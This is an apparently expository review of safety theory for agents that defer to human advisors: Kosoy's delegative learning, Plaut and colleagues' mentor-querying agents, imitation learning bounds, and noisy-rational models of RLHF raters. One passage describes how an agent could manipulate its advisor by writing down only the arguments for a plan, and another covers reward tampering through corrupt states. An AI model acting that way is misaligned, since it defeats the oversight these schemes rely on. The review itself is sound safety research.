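The theorem does not cover the following estimate. Suppose an agent with this modified check delegates about as often as the original, so the number of delegations grows as t^(1/4). Suppose also that each delegation carries the same small risk of a fatal lapse. The total risk is then at most the risk per delegation times the number of delegations, whether or not the lapses are independent. A horizon 10,000 times longer means 10 times as many delegations, so keeping this bound fixed requires the risk per delegation to be a tenth as large.

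Suppose the agent delegates 100 times at a horizon of 10,000. The 100 is arbitrary, since C is unknown. A 5% budget then allows about 500 fatal errors per million delegations. At a horizon of 100 million, the agent delegates 1,000 times and the budget allows about 50 per million. An overseer who had to approve every one of those 100 million steps could make only one fatal error per 2 billion decisions.

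The table shows what happens when the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer and the error budget stays the same.

| What reaches the overseer | Number of decisions | Allowed rate of fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,000 times as many | 1/10,000 of the old rate |
| Delegations, with ε fixed | 10 times as many | 1/10 |
| Delegations, with ε falling as 1/√t | 316 times as many | 1/316 |

An advisor who gets worse at everyday choices must therefore get better at avoiding traps, because the agent consults them more often.

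With a fixed budget, the loss is also no longer guaranteed to go to zero, as it is in the theorem. For the risk from lapses to shrink as fast as the other losses with ε fixed, the error rate would have to fall as 1/√t, to a hundredth of its old value in this example. This error rate also has to hold for the decisions the agent delegates, which may well be harder than average.

### Dangers that are already present

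A sane advisor has to respond perfectly to any danger that already exists. If a catastrophe could happen at any step until someone prevents it, each wasted step loses some long-run value, so the definition allows no delay. Kosoy wrote in 2017 that this was unrealistic for humans. It also made the model unsuitable for the use that interested her most, an AI that prevents catastrophes its operators can't.

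Her follow-up, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017), allows the advisor some lapses. In safe states, the advisor must still never do lasting damage. In dangerous states, where a catastrophe is impending, the advisor may do anything with probability δ per step, and the environment may also turn catastrophic with probability δ, whatever anyone does.

In the cases of most interest, the agent loses a share of value of order δ × τ^(1/4) × t^(3/4), where τ is the average time a good policy needs to reach safety. The factor t^(3/4) comes from the time the agent may spend in danger while learning. If τ is fixed, δ must fall faster than t^(−3/4) for the loss to vanish. A horizon 10,000 times longer then requires a lapse rate less than a thousandth as high. This requirement is much stricter than the reduction to a tenth in the rough calculation, because here something can go wrong at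 every step the agent spends in danger, not only when it delegates.

Kosoy gives an example in which the advisor alone almost certainly fails and the agent almost certainly succeeds. To reach safety, someone has to enter and submit the right string of n binary digits. Submitting a wrong string is fatal. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random, but can recognise the right string once it is complete. They submit it with probability ε, and a wrong one only with probability δ.

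The planning horizon grows as n⁶, while δ shrinks as n^(−5). Left alone, the advisor wanders among the possible strings for about 2^n steps. For n = 100, that is about 10^30 steps, each with a risk of about one in 10 billion. The agent has a fixed list of candidate strings. It enters one, delegates the decision to submit, and learns from the advisor's response. Its chance of catastrophe is at most of order n^(−1/4). If the constant were 1, n would have to be 10,000 for this bound to fall to 10%.

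Kosoy notes that the string can be read as a plan that the advisor approves or rejects. The advisor has to judge plans well but doesn't have to be able to think of them.

### Many small losses that nobody can undo

The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, but these can include traps. In response to the 2017 post, Cohen objected that the theorem seemed to cover only environments in which every state can be reached from every other, pointing to a line in the proof that sets aside unreachable states. That line removes only states that can't be reached from the start, so it leaves in traps, which are reachable. The objection still describes the agent's path fairly well, since a sane advisor and an agent that hasn't discarded the true hypothesis never lose long-run value.

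Kosoy also showed that a sane advisor is not enough in arbitrary environments. In her counterexample, the agent can take action *a*, *b* or *c* in one of two worlds. The correct action is *a* in one world and *b* in the other. The agent receives no reward until it takes *c*, which commits it. It then receives rewards for as long as it waited before committing, at a rate equal to the share of its earlier actions that were correct, and nothing after that.

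The advisor knows when to commit but chooses between *a* and *b* at random, with equal odds. Each wrong choice loses about one step's reward, which is small enough to count as an everyday mistake. Until someone commits, both worlds look the same and the advisor behaves the same way in both, so the agent cannot learn which world it is in until the knowledge is useless. Whatever the agent does, it loses at least half of the possible reward in one of the worlds. For example, if it takes *a* 70% of the time, it gets 70% of the possible reward in one world and 30% in the other.

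Although no single action in this environment is a trap, the agent can't recover from any of its mistakes. The definition of sanity assumes that a small loss is harmless, but here small losses add up until they are as bad as a trap. No finite set of states can represent the environment, because it has to keep a count of past actions with no upper limit. Kosoy considered a condition on the advisor that would also rule out small losses that arrive much later, but thought it might be too strict.

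### Setting the agent up without knowing the advisor

The agent's settings depend on ε, and would also depend on δ in a version that tolerates lapses. Cohen wanted a guarantee for designers who know neither number. He asked whether the agent's chance of an unsafe action could be limited to some multiple of the advisor's.

Kosoy replied that designers need both numbers to get the best bound. Designers who don't know them can assume a value of ε that shrinks as the horizon t grows, such as 1/√t. The assumed value eventually falls below any fixed ε, so the loss still goes to zero. But if the advisor's true ε were 1/1,000, the assumption would hold only beyond a horizon of 1,000,000, and designers who don't know ε can't tell whether their horizon is long enough.

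She had not studied the ratio Cohen asked about for agents that see their reward. For agents that don't, she gave approximate limits of e^(−β) on the advisor's risk at each step and t^(2/3)/β on the agent's risk over a horizon of t steps. With β = 100,000 and t = 1,000,000, the agent's limit is about 10%, while the advisor's is too small to matter.

Cohen's imitator needs a guess at the prior probability of the true model of the person, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that person is to fall into each trap. Kosoy attributed the difference to the programs' purposes, since Cohen's has to behave like the person it imitates, while hers has to come close to the best possible result, which her advisor doesn't achieve. Plaut and colleagues' agent also learns from a mentor, including in environments with infinitely many states.

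### Do such advisors exist?

The most serious objection is that nobody reliably avoids catastrophic actions. A reader asked Kosoy why she assumed an advisor who could, and gave the example of an AI partway through building a nuclear reactor that hands over to someone who doesn't understand reactors. A person who acts sensibly alone may not do so in a situation the AI has created.

Kosoy agreed that the problem was real. She suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning and act on a complicated plan only after writing down an explanation. The agent can take only actions that the advisor might take, so it would have to write an explanation that the advisor could have written and would find convincing. She acknowledged that this was not a sufficient defence against manipulation. The agent could write down every argument the advisor might think of for a plan and leave out the arguments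 against it.

Another reader asked whether the method is any safer than having a person review every action, or just less work. Kosoy answered that the current version is roughly a less laborious form of review, although a conservative one. The theorem therefore supports a limited claim about reliability, which is that delegation reduces how many decisions an overseer has to get right but does not make the overseer more accurate on those that remain.

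The advisor's task is harder still if the agent could tamper with its reward. Kosoy's 2017 post models this with corrupt states, in which neither the reward nor the advice can be trusted. The agent treats them as a single inescapable state with zero reward. The advisor must never enter one, and some nearly optimal course of action must avoid them all. Kosoy acknowledged that the model is extremely simplified and that real corruption may be a matter of degree. She hoped to replace the absolute ban on traps with a limit on how far the agent may depart from the advisor's behaviour. If the advisor loses long-run value only slowly, an agent that stays close enough to the advisor will also lose it slowly.

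Her later proposal, Hippocratic Timeline-Driven Learning (2021), instead has the human forecast their own success. As *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) explains, a person working on a long task regularly reports how likely they are to have succeeded or failed within the next hour, day or month if they carry on without help. The agent watches which actions raise or lower these forecasts, and learns when to act and when to leave the person to work. In a comment on that essay, Kosoy wrote that the assumptions about the user are weaker than in her earlier models. Another commenter pointed out that the user's forecasts still have to be well calibrated. People can soon check a forecast for the next hour, but on a project that lasts years, they may have to rely on long-range forecasts well before they can check them.

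## How often must the agent ask, and what does it inherit from its mentor?

Kosoy's agent can ask rarely because its world has finitely many states and it considers finitely many hypotheses. Outside such a world, an agent seldom meets exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge whether an old answer applies to a new situation. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can do this if its only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and their 2026 paper extends the result to an agent that also has to earn reward. As the horizon lengthens, their agent asks the mentor about a smaller share of its decisions, but asks more times in total. It also copies the mentor's mistakes, including on the many steps where it does not ask.

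In these papers the agent acts for T steps and every step counts equally, so T is both the length of the run and the planning horizon.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

At each step the agent sees the state and decides whether to ask the mentor. It never sees a reward or a risk, so everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues point out that its behaviour therefore cannot depend on which outcomes are catastrophic. Nobody has to define catastrophe for it, and the guarantee covers every definition that fits the assumptions.

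The main assumption is local generalization. A list of n numbers describes each state, so any two states have a distance between them. An action the mentor would take in one state may be riskier in a second state than what the mentor would do there, but the added risk of catastrophe is at most L times the distance between the states, where L is a constant. If L is 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, the added risk is at most one percentage point.

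For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption, and a better description would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know the description or L, but it must know how far the present state is from relevant earlier ones. That ability amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built yet.

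The agent combines such a detector with an ordinary learning program that predicts what the mentor would do. After each prediction, it searches its memory for a state within distance ε of the current one where it asked the mentor and the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor shows it. It also asks at random moments, because the learning program needs examples from familiar states too.

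### Why the mentor has to be predictable

Plaut and colleagues prove that if local generalization is the only assumption, any agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of its decisions is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe at long horizons, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

In their construction, each state is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe and the other is slightly dangerous, but knowing which is which in one section reveals nothing about the next. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, where it is wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving the million steps is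 about 1 in 77,000.

To rule this out, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that a program can learn. One condition that suffices is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states for which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no version of it brakes for a far obstacle and not for a near one. In the construction with sections, the dimension equals the number of sections, and the proof lets that number grow with the horizon. (A finite VC dimension also requires that the states are not too concentrated. If an adversary may pick them freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.)

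So the mentor's rule must be fairly simple as well as safe. If the agent could learn no pattern in a safe mentor's decisions, the mentor would have to answer a fixed share of all questions, however long the run.

### Three steps from prediction to reward

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a method for one problem into a method for a harder one.

The first starts from a program that is shown the mentor's action after every step and so makes only about d × ln T wrong predictions, where d is the dimension of the policy class. If the agent asks at only k random steps, the number of wrong predictions rises by a factor of about T/k.

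The second adds the memory check, which limits the extra risk from each wrong prediction to Lε. The check makes the agent ask about 1/ε^n additional questions, since covering an n-dimensional space takes roughly that many neighbourhoods of size ε.

The third concerns reward and needs no change to the agent. A wrong action can lead to a state from which the agent never recovers, but the agent then loses at most the reward of all T steps. Its expected reward is therefore below the mentor's by at most about T times the extra risk.

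Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions, and each adds a risk of T^(−2/(2n+2)), so the agent's risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by the product, T^(−1/(2n+2)). The agent asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions.

With n = 1, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps asks about 1,000 questions and makes about 10 wrong predictions. Each wrong prediction adds up to 1% to the risk, for a total of up to about 10%. With a horizon of 100 million steps, the agent asks about a million questions and makes about 100 wrong predictions, but each adds at most 0.01%, for a total of up to about 1%. The agent with the longer horizon relies less readily on old answers because its ε is a hundredth as large.

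The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks. The excess risk is of the same order, so the same percentages apply to it.

| Numbers needed to describe a state (n) | Share at 10,000 steps | Share at 100 million steps | Horizon at which the share reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10^8 steps |
| 2 | 22% | 4.6% | 10^12 steps |
| 10 | 66% | 43% | 10^44 steps |

Describing a street or a hospital patient takes far more than ten numbers, so in realistic tasks the agent would ask about nearly everything. If the range of states it visits doubles in every dimension, the bound on its questions about unfamiliar states rises by a factor of 2^n, or 1,024 for n = 10.

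Some of this is the ordinary difficulty of learning in many dimensions. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012, in a setting where every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no knowledge, so they expect that a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

An agent set up for a known horizon asks its random questions at the same rate throughout a run, so the falling share does not mean that it asks less as it goes along. To do that, it has to treat its lifetime as a series of runs, each twice as long as the one before, and lower the rate each time.

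### The mentor's own errors

All these risks are in addition to the mentor's own risk of causing a catastrophe within T steps. A mentor whose policy carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at every step is practically certain to cause one within 100 million steps. At that horizon, an agent with n = 1 may have an excess risk close to zero and still not be safe.

If the agent asks about only 1 million of the 100 million steps in a run, the mentor's workload falls to a hundredth, but they must be as reliable as if they had taken every step themselves. The agent follows the mentor's policy on the other 99 million steps too, and those steps can also do damage. A 5% error budget therefore allows only 5 fatal errors per 10 billion steps, compared with 5 per 100 million answers if only the answers could do damage.

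Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero. They think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

Kosoy's agent can outperform an advisor who makes poor everyday choices, because it observes its own reward. Plaut and colleagues' agent does not observe rewards, so it cannot discover that its mentor's choices are poor.

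The model also leaves out lapses of attention, because it treats the mentor as a fixed rule that always gives the same answer in the same state. A real person might make a slip that they would not repeat, and the agent would store it with the other answers. The memory check would then allow that action in any state within ε of the one where the slip occurred, and only the learning program could stop the agent from repeating it.

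### How errors in copying grow

An agent that learns from a person adds its own errors to theirs, and the added errors can grow faster than the length of the task. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed programs that learn to predict an expert's actions by watching them. Suppose such a program errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the penalty for a bad step is at most 1. Over T steps, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. This is because the program has T chances to make a first mistake, after which it may be in states the expert never demonstrated and can go wrong at every remaining step.

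With ε = 0.1%, the bound is 10 units over 100 steps and 1,000 units over 1,000 steps, which is the maximum possible. A less extreme case is a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before and is wrong 0.1% of the time when the previous item is correct. With correct inputs, it would average one mistake in 1,000 items. If it has to rely on its own output, the expected number of mistakes is up to about 5 in 100 items and 284 in 1,000, according to a formula from earlier work quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

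Their remedy, DAgger, lets the program act while the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program learns from all the labels collected so far, then acts again, and the cycle repeats, so it gets practice in dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes. The extra loss falls to about uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

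If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 10 and ε = 0.1%, the extra cost is 10 units over 1,000 steps and 100 over 10,000, or 0.01 units per step in both cases. But if a wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is of order T and the extra cost again grows with the square of T. The expert also has to know the right action in situations they would never have got into, so their skill at the task may not be a good guide to the quality of their labels.

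*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that programs that learn only from recorded demonstrations can often avoid the quadratic growth, which researchers had long thought unavoidable. Its result concerns programs trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Language models learn to predict text in the same way. The proof limits the chance that the program ever departs from the expert during a run, rather than counting errors step by step. A departure can reduce the reward by at most R, the most that a run can yield, so the loss is at most R times a number that does not involve the length of the run.

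For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the bound on the loss is 8R × ln(2M/δ)/N, where M is the number of candidate policies, N is the number of demonstrations and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the loss below 1% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000, though the expert must demonstrate a thousand times as many steps for the longer runs.

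The result requires one of the candidates to match the expert exactly and the program to use the same rule throughout the run. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, M would grow exponentially with the run's length, and the bound would grow too. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss, as a share of the reward, stayed level or fell slightly as runs got longer.

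Experts who vary their choices, as people do, are harder to copy. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and tasks become ten times longer. To keep the total loss below the same fixed amount, a designer needs about ten times as many demonstrations from a consistent expert, but may need a hundred times as many from an inconsistent one. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, correcting the program while it acts, as DAgger does, would not reduce either number. It can still help in some cases, such as when each step needs its own rule.

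### Copying in a world that never restarts

Both DAgger and the method of Foster and colleagues rely on many complete runs, each from a fresh start. This suits a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not one that has only a single car. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator for a world that never restarts. This is the imitator Cohen compared with Kosoy's agent.

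The imitator keeps a list of models of the person it copies and considers those that remain reasonably probable. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person. Suppose one model assigns 90% to action A and 10% to action B, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator takes A with probability 60%, takes B with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%.

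If the first model is the true one, the person chooses B in 10% of cases when asked, so B happens 13% of the time overall instead of 10%. As long as the true model stays on the list, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the person always acted, where θ is the probability of asking. That factor never exceeds 2. So if the person's chance of a fatal action is at most one in a million in every situation, the imitator's is at most two in a million at each step, and the total risk still grows in proportion to the horizon.

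Cohen and colleagues also prove a much weaker guarantee for events that depend on a whole sequence of choices, such as gradually drifting into a dangerous situation. The factors of 1 + θ can multiply, so if the probabilities of asking add up to 100 over a run, an event could become up to e^100 times as likely. Their limit on that sum grows as t^(2/3) over t steps. Leaving out constants, the guarantee is informative only if the person's chance of causing the event is below about e^(−t^(2/3)), which is e^(−100) for 1,000 steps and e^(−10,000) for a million. Kosoy's theorem requires the same numbers for traps when the agent cannot see its reward. The worst case is rather contrived, though, since the imitator's doubt would have to make the event more likely at almost every step.

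The limit on questions is loose as well. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with a probability of 1%, and the threshold for staying on the list is 0.01%. The imitator could then ask at each of the first 5 quadrillion steps without exceeding the limit. The true model also has up to a 1% chance of dropping off the list at some point, after which none of the guarantees hold.

In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than this. It took over from a travel agent whose three clients would quit if their restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, the true model was among the imitator's models from the start, which Cohen and colleagues concede will often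 be impossible with a real person.

### An agent that assumes the worst

An agent that sees its reward can use a mentor without being limited to the mentor's performance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes one that considers many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until they make up a share β of its belief. It then judges each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better than that worst-case reward, or when every plan could end in zero reward.

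The agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as it would be if the mentor took over, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 1/2, and the agent learns to prefer the first.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For each such event, the agent's models include one that is identical to the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Observations made before the event can't distinguish this model from the true world, so if β is high enough, it stays among the models the agent considers. The agent then expects zero reward from any plan that causes the event immediately, and either does something else or asks the mentor.

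Suppose the true world starts with a probability of 1% and its twin is a thousand times less probable. The models the agent considers must then cover 99.99995% of its belief to keep the chance that it ever causes the event below 5%. This figure is the same for a thousand steps as for an endless run, because the theorem covers the agent's whole life. In theory, then, an agent's own caution can keep its risk from growing with the horizon, but the calculation is intractable for any rich set of models.

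The risk from the mentor has no such limit. The theorem doesn't cover steps on which the mentor acts, and Cohen and Hutter assume that people trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. The probability that the agent asks goes to zero, but they give no rate, so the number of questions may grow without limit and we can't say how small the mentor's error rate must be. If the mentor does something dangerous and by luck nothing bad follows, the event is no longer unprecedented. The twin world has turned out to be false, and the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent won't do the same thing.

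### Doing without a mentor

If a mentor's errors limit what an agent can guarantee, one response is to remove the mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either follows the policy or does nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Similar situations have similar rewards, and the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation.

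Such an agent cannot explore freely. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, following the policy on the first step without looking at the situation can have an infinite expected loss. Caution doesn't always work either. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps, and every situation is so unfamiliar that the policy might earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time. The agent must risk losing 999 to find out which, but if it never tries the policy, it may miss out on 1,000.

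Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give a method that works if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agent follows the policy only within a trusted region around the most familiar situation, and stops wherever its experience shows that the policy does harm. Its average regret per step goes to zero, but slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers.

The trusted region grows with the horizon, so this agent becomes less cautious as it plans further ahead, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent becomes more cautious. The difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which here is a large but finite loss. An agent with more steps ahead of it can tolerate a larger finite loss, but a longer horizon would not make a loss that ended all future reward tolerable. The method also depends on inaction being safe, which is not true for a car in moving traffic or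 a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

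## Do people err as noisy-rational models say?

Kosoy's t^(2/3) theorem assumes that people make serious mistakes exponentially less often than minor ones. Psychologists and economists have described human choice this way since the 1950s, and most methods for training AI systems on human judgments do too. But this noisy-rational model doesn't by itself determine whether people become more reliable as plans get longer. Long plans are easier to compare than short ones if people's errors depend on the total reward at stake, but length makes no difference if errors depend on the average reward per step. The best-known experiments with human raters used clips of a second or two, or of a few moves, which are too short and too similar in length to distinguish these cases.

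### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Someone who picks tea over coffee at odds of 2 to 1 should still do so when juice is available. If that is right, each option has a fixed weight, and the person picks options in proportion to their weights. The noisy-rational model sets the weight to e^(β × value), so the probability of preferring plan A to plan B is

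P(A over B) = e^(βV_A) / (e^(βV_A) + e^(βV_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where V_A and V_B are the values of the plans. Only the difference between them matters. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published an equivalent formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and chess ratings work similarly, with a lead in points predicting the chance of a win.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to teach programs tasks that are hard to specify. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a program's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. A second program looked for the reward function that best predicted their choices, treating a clip's value as the sum of its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, still presents the formula as the standard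 way to train the reward models that score a language model's answers.

### Total reward or average reward

Suppose β is 1 and plan A earns 0.01 more reward per step than plan B. Over 10 steps A is ahead by 0.1, and a person whose noise applies to total reward picks A 52.5% of the time. Over 1,000 steps A is ahead by 10, and the same person picks A 99.995% of the time. A person whose noise applies to average reward sees a difference of 0.01 at either length and picks A 50.2% of the time.

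Other kinds of noise give results in between. An overseer might judge each step separately, with independent errors, and add up the judgments. The errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Or an overseer might judge total reward but look no more than 50 steps ahead, and so miss any advantage after that.

The table gives the chance of picking plan A in each case. The last column converts the noise to the scale used in Kosoy's theorem, which requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3).

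| What the noise applies to | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Growth of β with horizon t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 52.5% | 99.995% | nearly 100% | t |
| Each step, with independent errors | 50.7% | 57% | 96% | √t |
| Total reward over the next 50 steps | 52.5% | 62% | 62% | none |
| Average reward per step | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.2% | none |

Only noise on total reward meets the condition. An overseer who adds up independent judgments does become more reliable as the horizon lengthens, but only in proportion to √t, which is the threshold at which no agent can be sure of learning the goal in time.

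Even when noise applies to total reward, a longer plan can make a rater who compares finished plans more reliable, but not an advisor who chooses one action at a time, unless a single action has lasting effects. Suppose someone composes a 1,000-step plan, with two actions to choose from at each step, by picking among all possible plans with odds that follow total reward. Because the rewards add up, the odds at each step don't depend on the other steps, and this person takes the better action 50.2% of the time however long the plan is.

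### What people respond to

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested which quantity best predicts people's choices. They taught participants to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50 and ended the trip, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared pairs of clips, which gave 1,812 usable answers from 50 participants.

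A model that used the summed reward of each clip gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 54%, barely better than a coin toss. A model that used regret gave them 57%. Regret measures how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best ones, so it also counts the value of the van's final position. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is about to hit a brick wall but has lost nothing yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Summed reward favours the first clip because it ends just before the crash, while regret favours the second.

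People evidently look past the end of a clip, so their answers depend on how well they foresee what comes next. *SP3O* (2026) points out that a rater may not know the best way to continue. It models raters as extrapolating the behaviour they are watching, so they prefer a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, even if both are equally close on average. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner mistakes regret-based answers for judgments of reward. The learner then has a score for each action that already includes the later consequences. An agent could act well on such scores without planning ahead, but only if the raters had foreseen those consequences correctly.

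None of this evidence shows whether people's choices depend on total or average reward. When all clips have about the same length, dividing by length only changes the scale of the reward, and Knox and colleagues fitted that scale to the data. A direct test would have the same people compare plans of very different lengths whose rewards the experimenter knows.

Indirect evidence gives little support to the favourable case. In perception, the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are judging. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs a difference of about 20 grams when the weight is a kilogram. If judgments of plans work like judgments of weight, people notice percentages of the total, and a longer horizon brings no gain. People also care less about later rewards, though economists' estimates of how much less vary widely, as Skalse and Abate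 (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A person who discounts faster than the agent has a shorter horizon, like the overseer in the table who looks only 50 steps ahead.

Some errors don't depend on the stakes. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5%, however much better one option is. They assumed this rate rather than measuring it, for contractors who took three to five seconds per answer and had little at stake in each. But with any such floor, even one in a million, the noisy-rational model fails where Kosoy's theorem most depends on it, because increasing β can't reduce a person's fixed rate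 of slips to the trap probabilities the theorem requires.

### When every comparison has the same answer

If noise does apply to total reward, people can judge long plans easily, but their judgments are hard to learn from. Suppose a learner compares every plan with the same poor plan, C. Plan A is 10 units better than C, and plan B is 11 units better. With β = 1, people choose C over A about 45 times in a million and C over B about 17 times in a million. To tell whether A or B is better, the learner would need roughly 300,000 comparisons of each with C, but only about 20 direct comparisons of A with B.

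The cause is that the curve flattens as the difference in reward grows. At a difference of z its slope is about e^(−z), so a small error in the estimated probability becomes an error about e^z times larger in the estimated reward. If R_max is the largest possible difference, the number of comparisons needed for a guarantee can grow as e^(R_max). With up to 1 unit of reward per step, this factor is about 22,000 for a 10-step task and about 10^43 for a 100-step task. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) analyzes tasks of this kind, where preferences depend on the reward summed over all steps, and includes constants for how hard it is to recover reward from preferences.

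Noise on average reward avoids saturation but makes small differences hard to detect. A difference of 0.01 per step shifts the preference by a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting that shift takes about 160,000 comparisons at any length.

Saturation also makes it hard to learn how bad an outcome is. A plan that loses 15 units and a plan that loses 1,500 are both rejected in favor of a safe plan practically every time, so a learner that sees only these comparisons cannot tell the two losses apart. It needs to know the difference whenever it weighs a risk against a gain. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and refusing it pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. People who rank the outcomes without error put winning first, refusing second and losing last in both cases, so their rankings don't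 show whether to gamble. As in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result, the learner could infer the size of the stakes only from people's mistakes, and the model predicts almost no mistakes when the stakes are very large.

### Removing the exponential

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that exponential growth can be avoided, which theorists had suspected was impossible, by changing which answers are compared. Their method starts with the original language model as the opponent and searches for answers that beat it nearly as often as the best possible answers would. Those answers may be far from the best, but they are better than the opponent's by a fixed amount, so they become the new opponent. After about R_max rounds, the opponent is good enough that comparisons with it are informative again.

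The number of comparisons then grows as R_max^7 instead of e^(R_max). Leaving out all other factors, the new bound is lower only when R_max is above about 21. At R_max = 100 it is 10^14 comparisons, which is far fewer than 10^43 but still too many to ask people to make. The proof assumes that people follow the noisy-rational formula exactly, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the best policy isn't too far from the original model. The main theorem also assumes that preferences are linear in a known set of features, though Chen and colleagues relax this in an appendix. In tests on a language model with 8 billion parameters, with a reward model in place of human raters, their method won 73.3% of comparisons against the original model, while two older methods won 73.0% and 72.4%.

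Li and Yan (2025) showed in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some older methods can take exponentially many rounds to learn, and that this is not just a product of loose proofs. In their example, there are three possible answers, worth 1, 0 and 0. One method keeps asking people to compare the two worthless answers with each other and never with the good one, although those are the comparisons that remain uncertain. With probability at least 16%, its score stays at least half a unit below the best for exp(r_max/w)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the method considers possible and w is the weight of a penalty for departing from the original model. With r_max = 1 and w = 0.02, a typical weight in practice, that is more than 10^21 rounds.

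Li and Yan address this by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from the previous one. The regret is then polynomial in every parameter and grows over T rounds as T^((w+1)/(w+2)), or roughly √T when w is small. Their proof covers only a single decision with a fixed list of actions, which is very different from the setting of a long-running agent.

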